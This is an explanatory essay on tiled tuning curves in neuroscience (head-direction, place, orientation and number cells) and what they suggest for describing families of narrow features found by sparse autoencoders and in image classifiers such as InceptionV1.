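# Population coding with tiled tuning curves, and what it offers for reading families of narrow features in neural networks

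## What tuning curves, population codes and feature families are

In population coding, many neurons jointly represent one quantity, and each neuron responds to some of its values. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, review examples from across the nervous system: neurons encode the direction of an air current in crickets, location in rats, the orientation of an edge in the visual cortex, and the direction of an upcoming arm movement in monkeys. In these cases, one neuron's activity is usually not enough to recover the quantity, so a decoder has to combine the activity of several.

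Researchers who break down a language model's internal activity sometimes find a similar family of components. Each becomes active for a small range of one variable, such as a year or a length, and neighboring ranges overlap. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks compute their outputs, usually label components one at a time. Neuroscientists have long treated a bank of tuned neurons as a single object with a few parameters, and some of their methods may also work on these families.

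### Neurons that cover the compass

Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, described neurons that fire rapidly only while the rat's head points within one sector of the horizontal plane, usually about 90° wide, regardless of where the rat is in the enclosure. The firing rate peaks near the middle of the sector and falls roughly linearly on either side. Different cells have different sectors, which together cover the full circle. Muller, Ranck and Taube (1996), in *Head direction cells*, liken the whole set to a compass in which each heading activates a different subset of the cells.

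A cell's tuning curve is a plot of its average firing rate against head direction. The direction at the peak is the cell's preferred value. The width is the span of directions over which the rate rises above background, but some authors use the standard deviation of a fitted bell curve instead, so widths from different papers are not always comparable. A set of curves tiles the variable when their preferred values differ, neighbouring curves overlap and the curves together cover every value.

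An idealised bank makes this concrete. Take twelve cells with preferred directions at 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 330°. Each fires 40 spikes per second at its preferred direction and falls silent 45° away from it:

f_i(θ) = 40 × max(0, 1 − |θ − θ_i| / 45°)

Here θ is the heading, θ_i is the preferred direction of cell i, and |θ − θ_i| is the shorter angle between them. The cell that prefers 270°, due west, fires 20 spikes per second at headings of both 247.5° and 292.5°. Its rate shows how far the heading is from west, but not on which side. Every unit with a single symmetrical peak has this ambiguity. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes it for neurons tuned to orientation.

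The neighbouring cell at 300° resolves the ambiguity. It is silent at 247.5° and fires about 33 spikes per second at 292.5°. It also distinguishes every other pair of headings that produce the same response in the western cell, because two different directions equally far from 270° are never equally far from 300°. This works only because the sectors overlap. If they met edge to edge, only one cell would be active at a time and the left-right ambiguity would remain inside each sector.

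Tuning curves describe average responses. A neuron's spike count varies each time the same heading recurs, and a common simple model, which Pouget and colleagues adopt, treats the count as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. The preferred value is only a convenient label for a neuron, because the stimuli it encodes best depend on the amount of noise. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated which stimuli these are for a neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve. With little noise, they lie near the steep flanks of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus changes the rate most. With enough noise, they move to the peak.

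A few broad tuning curves can also cover a circle. In their review, Pouget and colleagues give the example of the cricket, which has four wind-sensitive neurons with preferred directions near 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Each neuron's tuning curve is close to a cosine with its negative half cut off, so it responds to half of all wind directions. Pouget and colleagues contrast this with a model of the visual cortex in which many bell-shaped curves, each with a standard deviation of 15°, are spread evenly over the range. Both are population codes, but only the cortical model has a long row of narrow, nearly identical units like those in a feature family.

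### From a bank of curves to one curve in space

The responses of N units to a single value of a variable are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. As the variable sweeps through its range, the point traces a path. If the tuning curves are continuous, the path is continuous and forms a one-dimensional manifold, regardless of N. For a circular variable such as heading, the path is a closed loop.

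The smallest useful case has two units with cosine tuning, 90° apart:

f₁(θ) = cos θ  and  f₂(θ) = cos(θ − 90°) = sin θ

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ, the joint response traces a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the angle of each point on the circle is the encoded angle. (Firing rates cannot be negative, but adding a constant baseline to each unit only shifts the circle.) A single unit is ambiguous because its response is the projection of the circle onto one axis, where every point except the two ends comes from two points on the circle. The second unit's response distinguishes those two points.

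How well the second unit resolves the ambiguity depends on the tuning. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that as the offset between the two cosines grows beyond 90°, the circle flattens into an ellipse. At 180° the second unit's response is the first's with its sign reversed, so the ellipse collapses to a line and the ambiguity returns. Some pairs of tuning curves produce a path that crosses itself, so that two different values share one response. Adding a third unit can give those values different responses.

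Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish two kinds of dimension. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can label every point on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. A warped ring still needs only one angle to label its points but may occupy three dimensions or many more. Researchers usually estimate the embedding dimension of recorded activity with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They count how many directions are needed to reach some share of the total variance, often 80%, so the estimate depends on the threshold.

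In the idealised version of the cricket's code, four neurons encode one angle, but the path their responses trace occupies four dimensions. At most two neurons are active at once, so the path consists of four quarter-circles, each in the plane of two neighbouring neurons. Subtracting each neuron's response from that of the neuron with the opposite preferred direction turns the path back into a flat circle. Narrower tuning raises the embedding dimension further. The bank of twelve compass cells also encodes one angle, but its path occupies all twelve dimensions, while Kriegeskorte and Wei found that very broad curves leave almost all the variance in two. An observer therefore cannot infer how many quantities a population encodes from the number of tuned units or the number of flat dimensions. The shape of the path does not determine the tuning curves either, since different sets of curves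 can trace the same shape.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

In an artificial network, activations take the place of firing rates. They are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At a given layer, the residual stream for one token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as a population response is a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

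A feature is a direction in that space along which the activations reach out on some recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of a particular city. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write it as follows:

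z = ReLU(xW),  x̂ = zD

The vector x holds the activations, and the learned matrix W turns them into a score for each feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, giving the feature activations z. Each row of D is one feature's direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by z, is the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on activity in z. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, had 8 or 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and used sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256 active features.

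Features need not come from SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers give as sparse a basis as SAE features do. A tuning curve can be measured for either kind of unit, for example by varying the year in a sentence and plotting the unit's average activation for each year.

A feature is narrow when it is active over only a small part of the variable's range. A feature that responds only to years around 1940 is narrow, unlike one that grows stronger from 1900 to 1999. A feature family is a set of narrow features that divide one variable's range among them.

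Such a family can arise from simple geometry. Suppose the activations lie on the two-unit circle and an SAE feature has an encoder direction at angle θ_i and a threshold b. Its activation is then max(0, cos(θ − θ_i) − b). With b = 0 the feature responds to half the circle, like a cricket neuron. With b = 0.71 it responds to a 90° sector, like a head-direction cell, and a higher threshold narrows the sector further. The same circle can therefore support four features or forty, depending on the threshold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The features tiled the circle in shorter arcs as their number grew, and the training loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them.

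A list of features can therefore be far longer than the list of things a network represents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with a dictionary of 100 million features used so many of them on a single common manifold that it discovered only 3 million distinct ones. We don't yet know whether real SAEs waste capacity on this scale. When the toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. The geometry of real activations may be closer to that case.

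Bhalla and colleagues borrow the word "tiling" from the neuroscience of population codes and contrast it with what they call capture. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the whole manifold, and all of them are active at every point on it. The pair of cosine units in the compass example is the closest match. In tiling, features specialise in separate stretches of the manifold, as the twelve compass cells do. In the SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, they found a pattern less tidy than either, which they call dilution, where many redundant features have overlapping ranges and only some are selective. A real feature family may therefore need much sorting before it looks like a row of evenly spaced curves.

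### When a short description can replace the list

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that each respond to a range of character counts in a line of text. A catalogue would list the ten features separately, but a neuroscientist would be inclined to describe them together by giving the variable, one template curve and a rule for where its copies sit. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the problem with stopping at the catalogue, which is that the description may be true but is needlessly complicated.

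Listing a preferred direction, a width and a peak rate for each of the compass's twelve cells takes 36 numbers. The short description needs four: a width and a peak rate for the template, a starting direction and a step. With a hundred cells, the list would need 300 numbers and the short description would still need four. The saving is smaller for real cells. Taube and colleagues measured peak rates from 5 to 115 spikes per second, so each cell needs its own peak rate, which raises the short description for twelve cells from four numbers to 15. If the widths and the spacing were also irregular, the short description would save nothing. The comparison is only fair at equal accuracy, since any list can be made short by allowing enough error.

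To be accurate, a description of a family must first predict how its members respond. A template and a spacing rule drawn from eleven cells should predict the tuning curve of the twelfth before anyone measures it. They should also predict when a unit doesn't respond. If a feature responds to years around 1940 and also to some unrelated kind of text, the template leaves out part of its response. Sometimes a description fails because it uses the wrong variable. Among the features for years in Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found some that track the last digit, and so peak once every ten years, and others that represent the decade. A single bump can't fit the features that track the last digit. A description with two variables, digit and decade, might fit both kinds, but it would need a second template.

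Units also act on one another, so a description of only their responses leaves out the computation. Twelve cells have 144 possible connections if each can also connect to itself. If the strength of a connection depends only on the angle between the two cells' preferred directions, seven numbers can replace the 144, one for each separation from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. In a language model, the corresponding connections are the weights through which features in one layer affect features in a later one. Gurnee and colleagues describe what certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, do both as a large table of weights between pairs of features and as a single twist that lines up one curve with another. The twist can replace the table only to the extent that it reproduces the table's entries.

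Interventions are the hardest test of a description, because it can fit every recorded response and still be wrong about what the network uses. On the two-unit circle, a heading of 0° is the point (1, 0) and a heading of 90° is (0, 1). Moving the activity from the first point to the second should make everything downstream behave as though the heading were 90°. Turning up the second unit alone gives (1, 1), a point off the circle that no heading produces. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why attempts to steer a model through a single feature often work badly. A description in terms of the angle alone predicts the result of the first intervention but not the second. If that prediction fails, or if units regularly act one at a time in ordinary operation, the list still holds information that the short description has lost.

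## Recordings of neurons tuned to direction, place, orientation and number

The twelve compass cells in the worked example have the same tuning width and peak firing rate, and their preferred directions are spaced 30° apart. Real banks of neurons are less regular. Most of what neuroscientists know about them comes from fine electrodes, which detect the spikes of single cells near the tip, and from calcium imaging, which films cells carrying a protein that brightens when they fire. Both methods sample only a small share of the cells in a brain area.

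### Head direction

Taube and colleagues used bundles of ten thin wires to record 239 cells in the postsubiculum of 16 rats. This area of cortex lies beside the hippocampus and is also called the dorsal presubiculum. Each rat searched for food pellets in a grey cylinder 76 cm across while a camera tracked two lights on its head. About a quarter of the cells (61) fired according to head direction. Another 36 fired in time with a brain rhythm called theta, and the other 142 did neither. The detailed measurements cover 24 of the directional cells, from seven rats.

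The triangles that Taube and colleagues fitted to these 24 curves had an average base of 83°, ranging from 57° to 118°. One side of a triangle could be 1.67 times as steep as the other. The preferred directions showed no sign of crowding around any one heading, but this doesn't mean they were evenly spaced. If 24 preferred directions fall at random around a circle, the largest gap between neighbours averages about 57°, whereas even steps would leave gaps of 15°. A starting direction and a fixed step would therefore describe randomly placed curves badly, even though the curves cover the circle without favouring any part of it. The statistical test in the 1990 paper doesn't distinguish random placement from even spacing, and it pools cells from several animals.

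Thirty-five years later, Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, studied the same question outside the laboratory. They caught six wild Egyptian fruit bats in Tanzania, implanted electrodes, and released them at night on an uninhabited island about 350 m long, each carrying a wireless recorder and a GPS unit. Of 406 cells, 97 (24%) were head-direction cells, 59 of them in the dorsal presubiculum and the rest in the neighbouring retrosplenial cortex. Their preferred directions again covered the circle uniformly. Each cell's preferred direction stayed nearly the same across the island, even though cliffs, boulders and tents hid most of the island from a bat at any moment. This held even when the moon had set or clouds covered the sky. The tuning took several nights to settle, which suggests that the bats were learning the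 island's layout.

The bats' curves averaged 117° wide at half the peak height, with a standard deviation of 35°. Palgi and colleagues call this slightly wider than in rodents. The difference is larger when compared with the 1990 cells, because a triangle with an 83° base is only about 42° wide at half its height. Some of the difference may come from using the bats' direction of flight, which GPS gave more reliably than the direction of the head. The two directions agree closely but not perfectly.

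*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher share of tuned cells. Duszkiewicz and colleagues recorded from the postsubiculum of 32 mice with 64-site probes and classified 1,602 of 1,835 excitatory cells, or 87%, as head-direction cells. The difference in species may matter, but so do the rules for counting. Duszkiewicz and colleagues left inhibitory cells out of the total and accepted any excitatory cell above a modest threshold of directional information. They also set the edge of the area at the point along the probe where directional tuning jumped, which tends to exclude untuned cells. Taube and colleagues, by contrast, sorted cells largely by watching the rat and listening to the firing, and they left one cell with weak but reliable directional tuning unclassified.

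In mice, Duszkiewicz and colleagues also recorded 427 fast-spiking cells, the most common inhibitory type in the cortex. Unlike ordinary head-direction cells, these cells had broad tuning curves, many with several peaks. Some cells fired for two opposite headings and others for three headings 120° apart. The curves were nonetheless stable, and a decoder could recover the mouse's heading accurately from these cells alone. In a simulation, adding up the responses of ordinary head-direction cells with random weights produced the same variety of shapes. Random connections from a regular bank of head-direction cells may therefore be enough to explain the irregular curves.

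Untuned cells are also unevenly distributed through the tissue. Preston-Ferrer, Coletta and colleagues (2016), in *Anatomical organization of presubicular head-direction circuits*, rotated awake rats while recording from identified cells. They found directional tuning mainly in layer 3 of the presubiculum, while cells in layer 2 were not tuned to direction and fired in time with the theta rhythm. Fast-spiking cells in these rats were only weakly tuned to direction but responded to the speed of head turns. Nearly all of this work treats direction as an angle in the horizontal plane. Williams, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space*, extend the account to animals that move in three dimensions, where one angle is not enough to specify where the head points.

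### Place

*The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971) introduced place cells but gave little evidence of an orderly set of tuning curves covering the space. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded 76 units (presumed single cells) from the hippocampus and an adjoining region in 23 rats, on a raised platform of 24 by 36 cm. Only eight fired solely or most strongly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and faced a particular way. Another 21 followed movements such as sniffing or walking, 14 followed arousal or attention, two seemed to depend on what the rat expected, and 31 had no response that they could interpret. The clearest spatial unit fired only when the rat was in the right position and an experimenter's hand was holding it by the shoulders. Switching off the lights abolished the response. Their claim about spatial firing rested on eight units, with no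 tuning curves of the modern kind, and they called it preliminary.

Later experimenters used larger samples and let rodents run freely in boxes or along short tracks. In these settings, a typical place cell fires in one region, called its place field, and the fields of different cells together cover the floor. This is the two-dimensional version of the compass bank, but it doesn't scale to very large spaces. Egyptian fruit bats fly through a corridor of air some 2 km wide and 0.5 km high on trips of up to 30 km. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021), in *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, calculated that covering this space with one laboratory-sized field per cell would take about 10¹³ neurons. The relevant part of the hippocampus contains roughly a hundred million times fewer.

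Eliav and colleagues recorded from hippocampal area CA1 while five bats flew back and forth between feeding points in a 200 m tunnel. Of 235 cells, 196 were place cells. These averaged 4.9 fields in each direction of flight, and some had more than ten. Only about one cell in eight had a single field. Fields ranged from 0.6 m to 32 m in length, and within a single cell the largest could be 20 times the length of the smallest. The bats flew at a nearly constant speed, so speed does not explain the differences in field size. Most cells also had different fields in the two directions of flight, so their firing depended on direction as well as position. In a 6 m enclosure, the same method found ordinary single fields.

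A cell whose earlier curve shows a single peak on a 2 m track may therefore have more peaks that the track was too short to reveal. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, had already found rat cells with several fields in a box of only 1.8 by 1.4 m, so multiple fields are not limited to bats or very long tunnels.

There may still be a compact way to describe such a bank. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak, 2025) models each cell as a random smooth landscape laid over the environment. The cell fires wherever the landscape rises above a threshold, so a high threshold leaves a few isolated fields and a lower one leaves more and larger fields. The model correctly predicts the statistics of field shapes and arrangements in bats and rodents, in one, two and three dimensions.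 It can predict how often fields of a given size occur in the next cell, but unlike a template with a spacing rule, it can't predict where that cell will fire, because field positions in the model are random. It would therefore fail the test of predicting a twelfth curve from eleven others.

Place fields are spread unevenly over the floor. In large enclosures, Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, found many small fields near the walls and fewer, larger ones in the interior. The two trends offset each other, so the overall distribution of activity across the population was the same everywhere. Rewards also distort the spacing. In *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, mice ran on a 180 cm treadmill belt with sugar water at the 50 cm mark. Imaging found about 90 place cells per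 animal, and their fields covered the whole belt but crowded around the reward. *Place cells in CA1 lack topographical organization of firing locations* reports, from imaging hundreds to a thousand cells at a time, that the cells are not arranged in the brain in the order of their fields. The diagonal band in many plots of place cells appears only after an analyst sorts the cells by preferred location.

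Published estimates of the share of hippocampal cells tuned to place range from 20% to 90%, according to Talpir, Sheintuch and colleagues (2025) in *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells*. They compared recordings from mouse CA1 with simulated populations containing known shares of place cells, and concluded that every active cell is a place cell in a familiar environment. In a new environment the share was lower, and many of the cells that a standard test rejects did respond to position, but their fields moved about. The conclusion leaves out silent cells. Many cells of the same type stay silent in a given environment for days, as Heredi, Olah and colleagues (2025) note in *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells*.

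The share of cells classified as place cells also depends on the environment. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, it was about 94% of active cells in two mazes but 79% in an open box. Place cells can also respond to variables other than position. *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility* reports that 81 of 166 mouse place cells, examined inside their place fields, also changed their firing with the animal's behaviour. Neuroscientists call a cell's response to a combination of variables mixed selectivity. A tuning curve plotted against only one of those variables averages over the others.

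### Orientation

Orientation tuning was discovered before either of these and became the textbook case. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording in cats from 1959 onwards, showed that many neurons in the primary visual cortex change their firing with the tilt of an edge on the retina. Kriegeskorte and Wei write that a bell-shaped curve describes this dependence well. The curve repeats every 180° because an edge rotated by that amount has the same orientation.

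These cells are also tuned to where on the retina the edge falls. An orientation curve is a slice through a response to at least two variables, measured at the position where the cell responds well. At another position, the same edge might produce no response at any tilt. The previous section's model of the visual cortex leaves out position. Its even spacing and single shared width are also assumptions that need checking against measured populations. Kriegeskorte and Wei also list conditions that alter a neuron's tuning, including the surrounding image, recent stimuli, attention and learning.

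Neurons tuned to orientation may have peaked curves because of how animals use orientation. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, notes that many sensory neurons have monotonic curves, which only rise or only fall and so have no preferred value inside the range. In Salinas's model, a small set of sensory neurons drives a larger set of motor neurons through weighted sums. The best sensory curves were peaked when the required motor responses went up and down across the range, and monotonic when the responses rose or fell steadily. Changing only how often each stimulus occurred never produced monotonic curves. Animals respond to a tilted bar with much the same kinds of movement whatever its angle, but they are more likely to need to act on a loud sound than a quiet one. The model also produced a mixture of peaked, monotonic and intermediate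 curves for depth from binocular vision, and recordings from a later visual area of the cortex contain the same mixture. The argument concerns which curves would work well, so it doesn't establish how any bank of tuned neurons came about.

### Number

For number, both kinds of curve appear in neighbouring patches of cortex. In the usual task, an animal sees a few dots, waits, and then judges whether a second display has the same number. Work by Andreas Nieder, Earl Miller and others, which *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* summarises, found cells with peaked curves in the macaque's prefrontal cortex and in the ventral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal lobe. Each cell fires most for one number and less for numbers further away. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that these curves are broader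 in cells that prefer larger numbers. It describes the same pattern in monkeys, humans and crows, though crows lack the layered cortex of mammals.

The widening is easier to describe on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. Nieder and Miller concluded in 2003 that number-tuned cells in monkeys follow the logarithm of number, as *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* notes. An idealised bank of this kind has the curves

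f_i(n) = R × exp(−(ln n − ln n_i)² / 2s²)

where n is the number shown, n_i is the preferred number of cell i, R is the peak rate, and s is a width that all the cells share. Suppose s is about 0.34, so that a cell's rate falls to half its peak when the number is 1.5 times too large or 1.5 times too small. A cell that prefers 4 then stays above half its peak from 2.7 to 6, a span of 3.3. A cell that prefers 20 does so from 13.3 to 30, a span of 16.7. On an ordinary scale, the curves get wider in proportion to the preferred number and lean towards the larger numbers. On the logarithmic scale, they are identical and symmetrical. A bank that seems to need a separate width for every cell may thus need only one, once the axis is right. (Why widths should grow with number at all is a matter for efficient-coding theory.)

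Zero has no logarithm, however, so it has no position on a logarithmic axis. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, found neurons in human patients that respond to zero, both as an empty display and as a numeral. The neurons represented zero along the number line with the other values, but they encoded an empty display differently from other small numbers, so the simple formula would need an exception for zero.

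These recordings are possible because some people with epilepsy have electrodes implanted for their treatment and agree to take part in research. In the first such study of number, nine patients did simple calculations during the recordings, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the human brain perceives small numbers better* (2023). *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Separate groups of neurons responded to the number of dots and to written numerals. The dot neurons had the graded fall-off seen in monkeys, while the numeral neurons lacked it and responded to numerals as separate categories. Only the dot neurons therefore resemble a row of overlapping curves, although both groups encode the numbers used in the calculations.

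*Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) describes cells in another part of the monkey's parietal lobe, the lateral intraparietal area, that have no preferred number. Within a tenth of a second of the display, their firing changed in a graded way with the number of items, from 2 to 32. Roitman and colleagues suggest that such cells add up the items and pass the total to cells with peaked tuning. An experiment must test a wide enough range of numbers to tell the two types apart. If it stops at five items, a cell that fires most for five could have its peak there or could fire even more for larger numbers.

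### What a tuning curve can establish

A good recording shows that a cell's firing depends reliably on a measured variable. Palgi and colleagues compared each bat cell's tuning with the tuning left after shuffling its spikes in time. Duszkiewicz and colleagues used a time-reversed control, which breaks the link between firing and heading but keeps the overall patterns of each. Taube and colleagues found that a cell's preferred direction, peak rate and range stayed stable for days. Chance is unlikely to explain results that pass checks like these.

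It is much harder to show that the rest of the brain uses the relation. A mouse's heading can be decoded from the activity of its fast-spiking cells, yet in the simulation random connections produced the same sort of tuning without any cell having to read out heading from them. If Mainali and colleagues are right that the inputs to CA1 are largely random, the positions of individual place fields may also serve no purpose of their own. The brain may still use these cells, but even a clean tuning curve can't show whether it does. The evidence has to come from changing the cells' activity and observing the animal's behavior.

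Choosing the variable is a separate difficulty, because experimenters can only plot firing against something they thought to measure. They can also easily confuse variables that go together in the experiment. A rat standing against the wall of a cylinder can't face straight towards the centre, because its body would have to stick through the wall, so some combinations of place and direction never occur. A cell tuned only to direction could then seem to prefer certain parts of the floor. Taube and colleagues divided the cylinder into twelve sections, plotted a separate direction curve for each, and found that the preferred direction hardly changed. Number can be confused with other variables too, since a display with more dots also contains more ink or is more crowded. Roitman and colleagues found that the responses did not depend on the size, density or colour of the items. In *Format-dependent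 and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, two crows saw items one after another, and the example neurons kept the same preferred numbers in a control version that gave every item the same duration.

The term "head direction" doesn't specify what the direction is relative to. In a single session where the surroundings stay still, a cell's tuning curve has the same shape whichever reference the cell uses, because an angle measured from magnetic north and one measured from a card on the wall differ by a constant. To separate the possible references, Duszkiewicz and colleagues rotated a distant landmark, and the cells' preferred directions turned with it. Palgi and colleagues found that the preferred directions of the cells they recorded on the island didn't turn with the moon, and they also ruled out the magnetic field as the source of the compass.

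These controls address only the rival variables that someone has thought of. Duszkiewicz and colleagues chose the head-direction system partly because it is simple enough to map in full. They point out that neurons in many other cortical areas respond to combinations of so many variables that an experiment can test only a small fraction of the possibilities. Most experiments also use only one task. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared spatial and memory tasks in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, and found that single neurons shift what they represent between tasks. A cell that one laboratory calls a place cell might have been named differently after another experiment, and the 31 units that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky could not interpret may have been tuned to something that nobody varied.

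## Measurements of tuned units and features in artificial networks

In an artificial network, unlike a brain, a researcher can record every unit on millions of inputs. The same input always produces the same activations, so any scatter around a tuning curve comes from differences between the inputs. But choosing the right variable is still difficult, and a clean curve is as easy to over-interpret as one recorded from a brain.

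### Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is a convolutional network, in which each layer applies its small filters at every position in the image. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in an early layer of the network that respond to curved edges, each at a different orientation. The network was trained to sort photographs into categories, not to detect curves.

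Cammarata and colleagues first varied the orientation of curves in natural images and plotted all ten neurons' responses together. Each neuron's response formed a nearly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, another started. They then drew artificial curves with known orientation and radius, a method taken from experiments on biological neurons. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded across a wide range of radii, and their responses changed little with colour or brightness. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a response by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth at fine scales than the plotted bumps suggest.

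They also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand to check what else one of the neurons responds to. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. Weak activations were far more common and matched curves less consistently. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. Some of the remaining images were mislabelled, because a visualisation of what drove the neuron revealed faint curves that the human eye had missed. A tuning curve measured only on drawn curves leaves out the neuron's responses to anything else.

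The ten neurons' preferred orientations don't quite cover the circle, leaving two large gaps on one side and smaller ones opposite. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations and help to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found features that match the known curve neurons, along with new ones that peak inside the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on activity, the double feature's maximum activation shrank and those of the two single features grew, so the double feature was probably a by-product of the autoencoder. Gorton presents these as examples from an early study, without a systematic count,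 but they show that a layer's features can leave fewer gaps than its neurons.

The family also changes with depth. Curve neurons one and two layers earlier also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, 180° away, rather like the fast-spiking cells in mice that fire for two opposite headings. This second response is gone by the layer with the ten neurons. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a set of hand-built curve neurons whose responses to drawn curves approximate the natural ones across radii and orientations, a reconstruction that few descriptions of tuned cells in a brain have been good enough to allow.

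### Number units, with and without training

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked in an image classifier for units tuned to number, like the number-tuned cells in monkeys. They trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then showed it 336 images of dots, 21 for each of 16 numbers from 1 to 30. The images came in three sets. In the first, the dots varied randomly in size and spacing. In the second, their total area and density stayed constant. In the third, their shapes varied but the outline around the whole group stayed the same size. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and showed no significant effect of the image set, alone or in combination with number.

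By this rule, 3,601 of the 37,632 units in the final layer (9.6%) were number-selective. Their preferred numbers ran from 1 to 30, but 78% of them preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6. The tuning curves widened as the preferred number grew, and on a logarithmic axis their widths were nearly constant, as in the monkey cells. A square-root or cube-root axis fitted about equally well, so the data support a compressed scale but not specifically a logarithmic one. Some of the units assigned to 1 or 30 had no real peak. Their responses only fell or only rose across the range, so the test assigned them the number at the end where the response was higher.

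Units tuned to number can appear without training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues randomly shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, another image classifier. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys the arrangement that training produced, and units tuned to number still appeared. The group's full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, followed in 2021. KAIST, the Korean university where they work, summarises it as evidence that innate functions can arise from the statistics of layered wiring without learning.

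Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the number units reported by Nasr and colleagues were an artefact of a small sample. They repeated the original test with more images. The original used seven images for each combination of number and image set, and 9.6% of units passed. With 20 images about 2% passed, and with 80 none did. In a network with random weights, 12.8% of units passed at the original sample size, more than in the trained network, and this share also fell sharply as images were added.

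This is only partly convincing. A unit whose response had nothing to do with number would pass a 1% significance test about once in a hundred tries, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 9.6% or 12.8%. The rule also requires that a unit show no detectable effect of the image set, and this matters more. A modest effect of dot size or spacing goes undetected with few images, but almost any such effect disqualifies the unit when there are enough images. It is more likely that many of these units respond to both number and other properties of the display, a mixed selectivity also found in the brain. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained specifically on number, by contrast, 68.4% of units passed, and about 60% still did at 100 images per combination.

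Even so, a shuffled network does nothing useful, so usefulness can't explain why its units are tuned. A large set of random weighted sums, each followed by a threshold, will include some that happen to respond most to an intermediate number of dots. Similarly, random connections were enough to reproduce the tuning of fast-spiking cells in mice. Nasr and colleagues did try to show that their units mattered. They trained a small extra network on the units' responses to judge whether two images had the same number of dots, and it was right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' response to their preferred number was down to 91% of its usual level. Both results show that the units carry information about number which another network can learn to read, but not whether number helped the original network to name objects.

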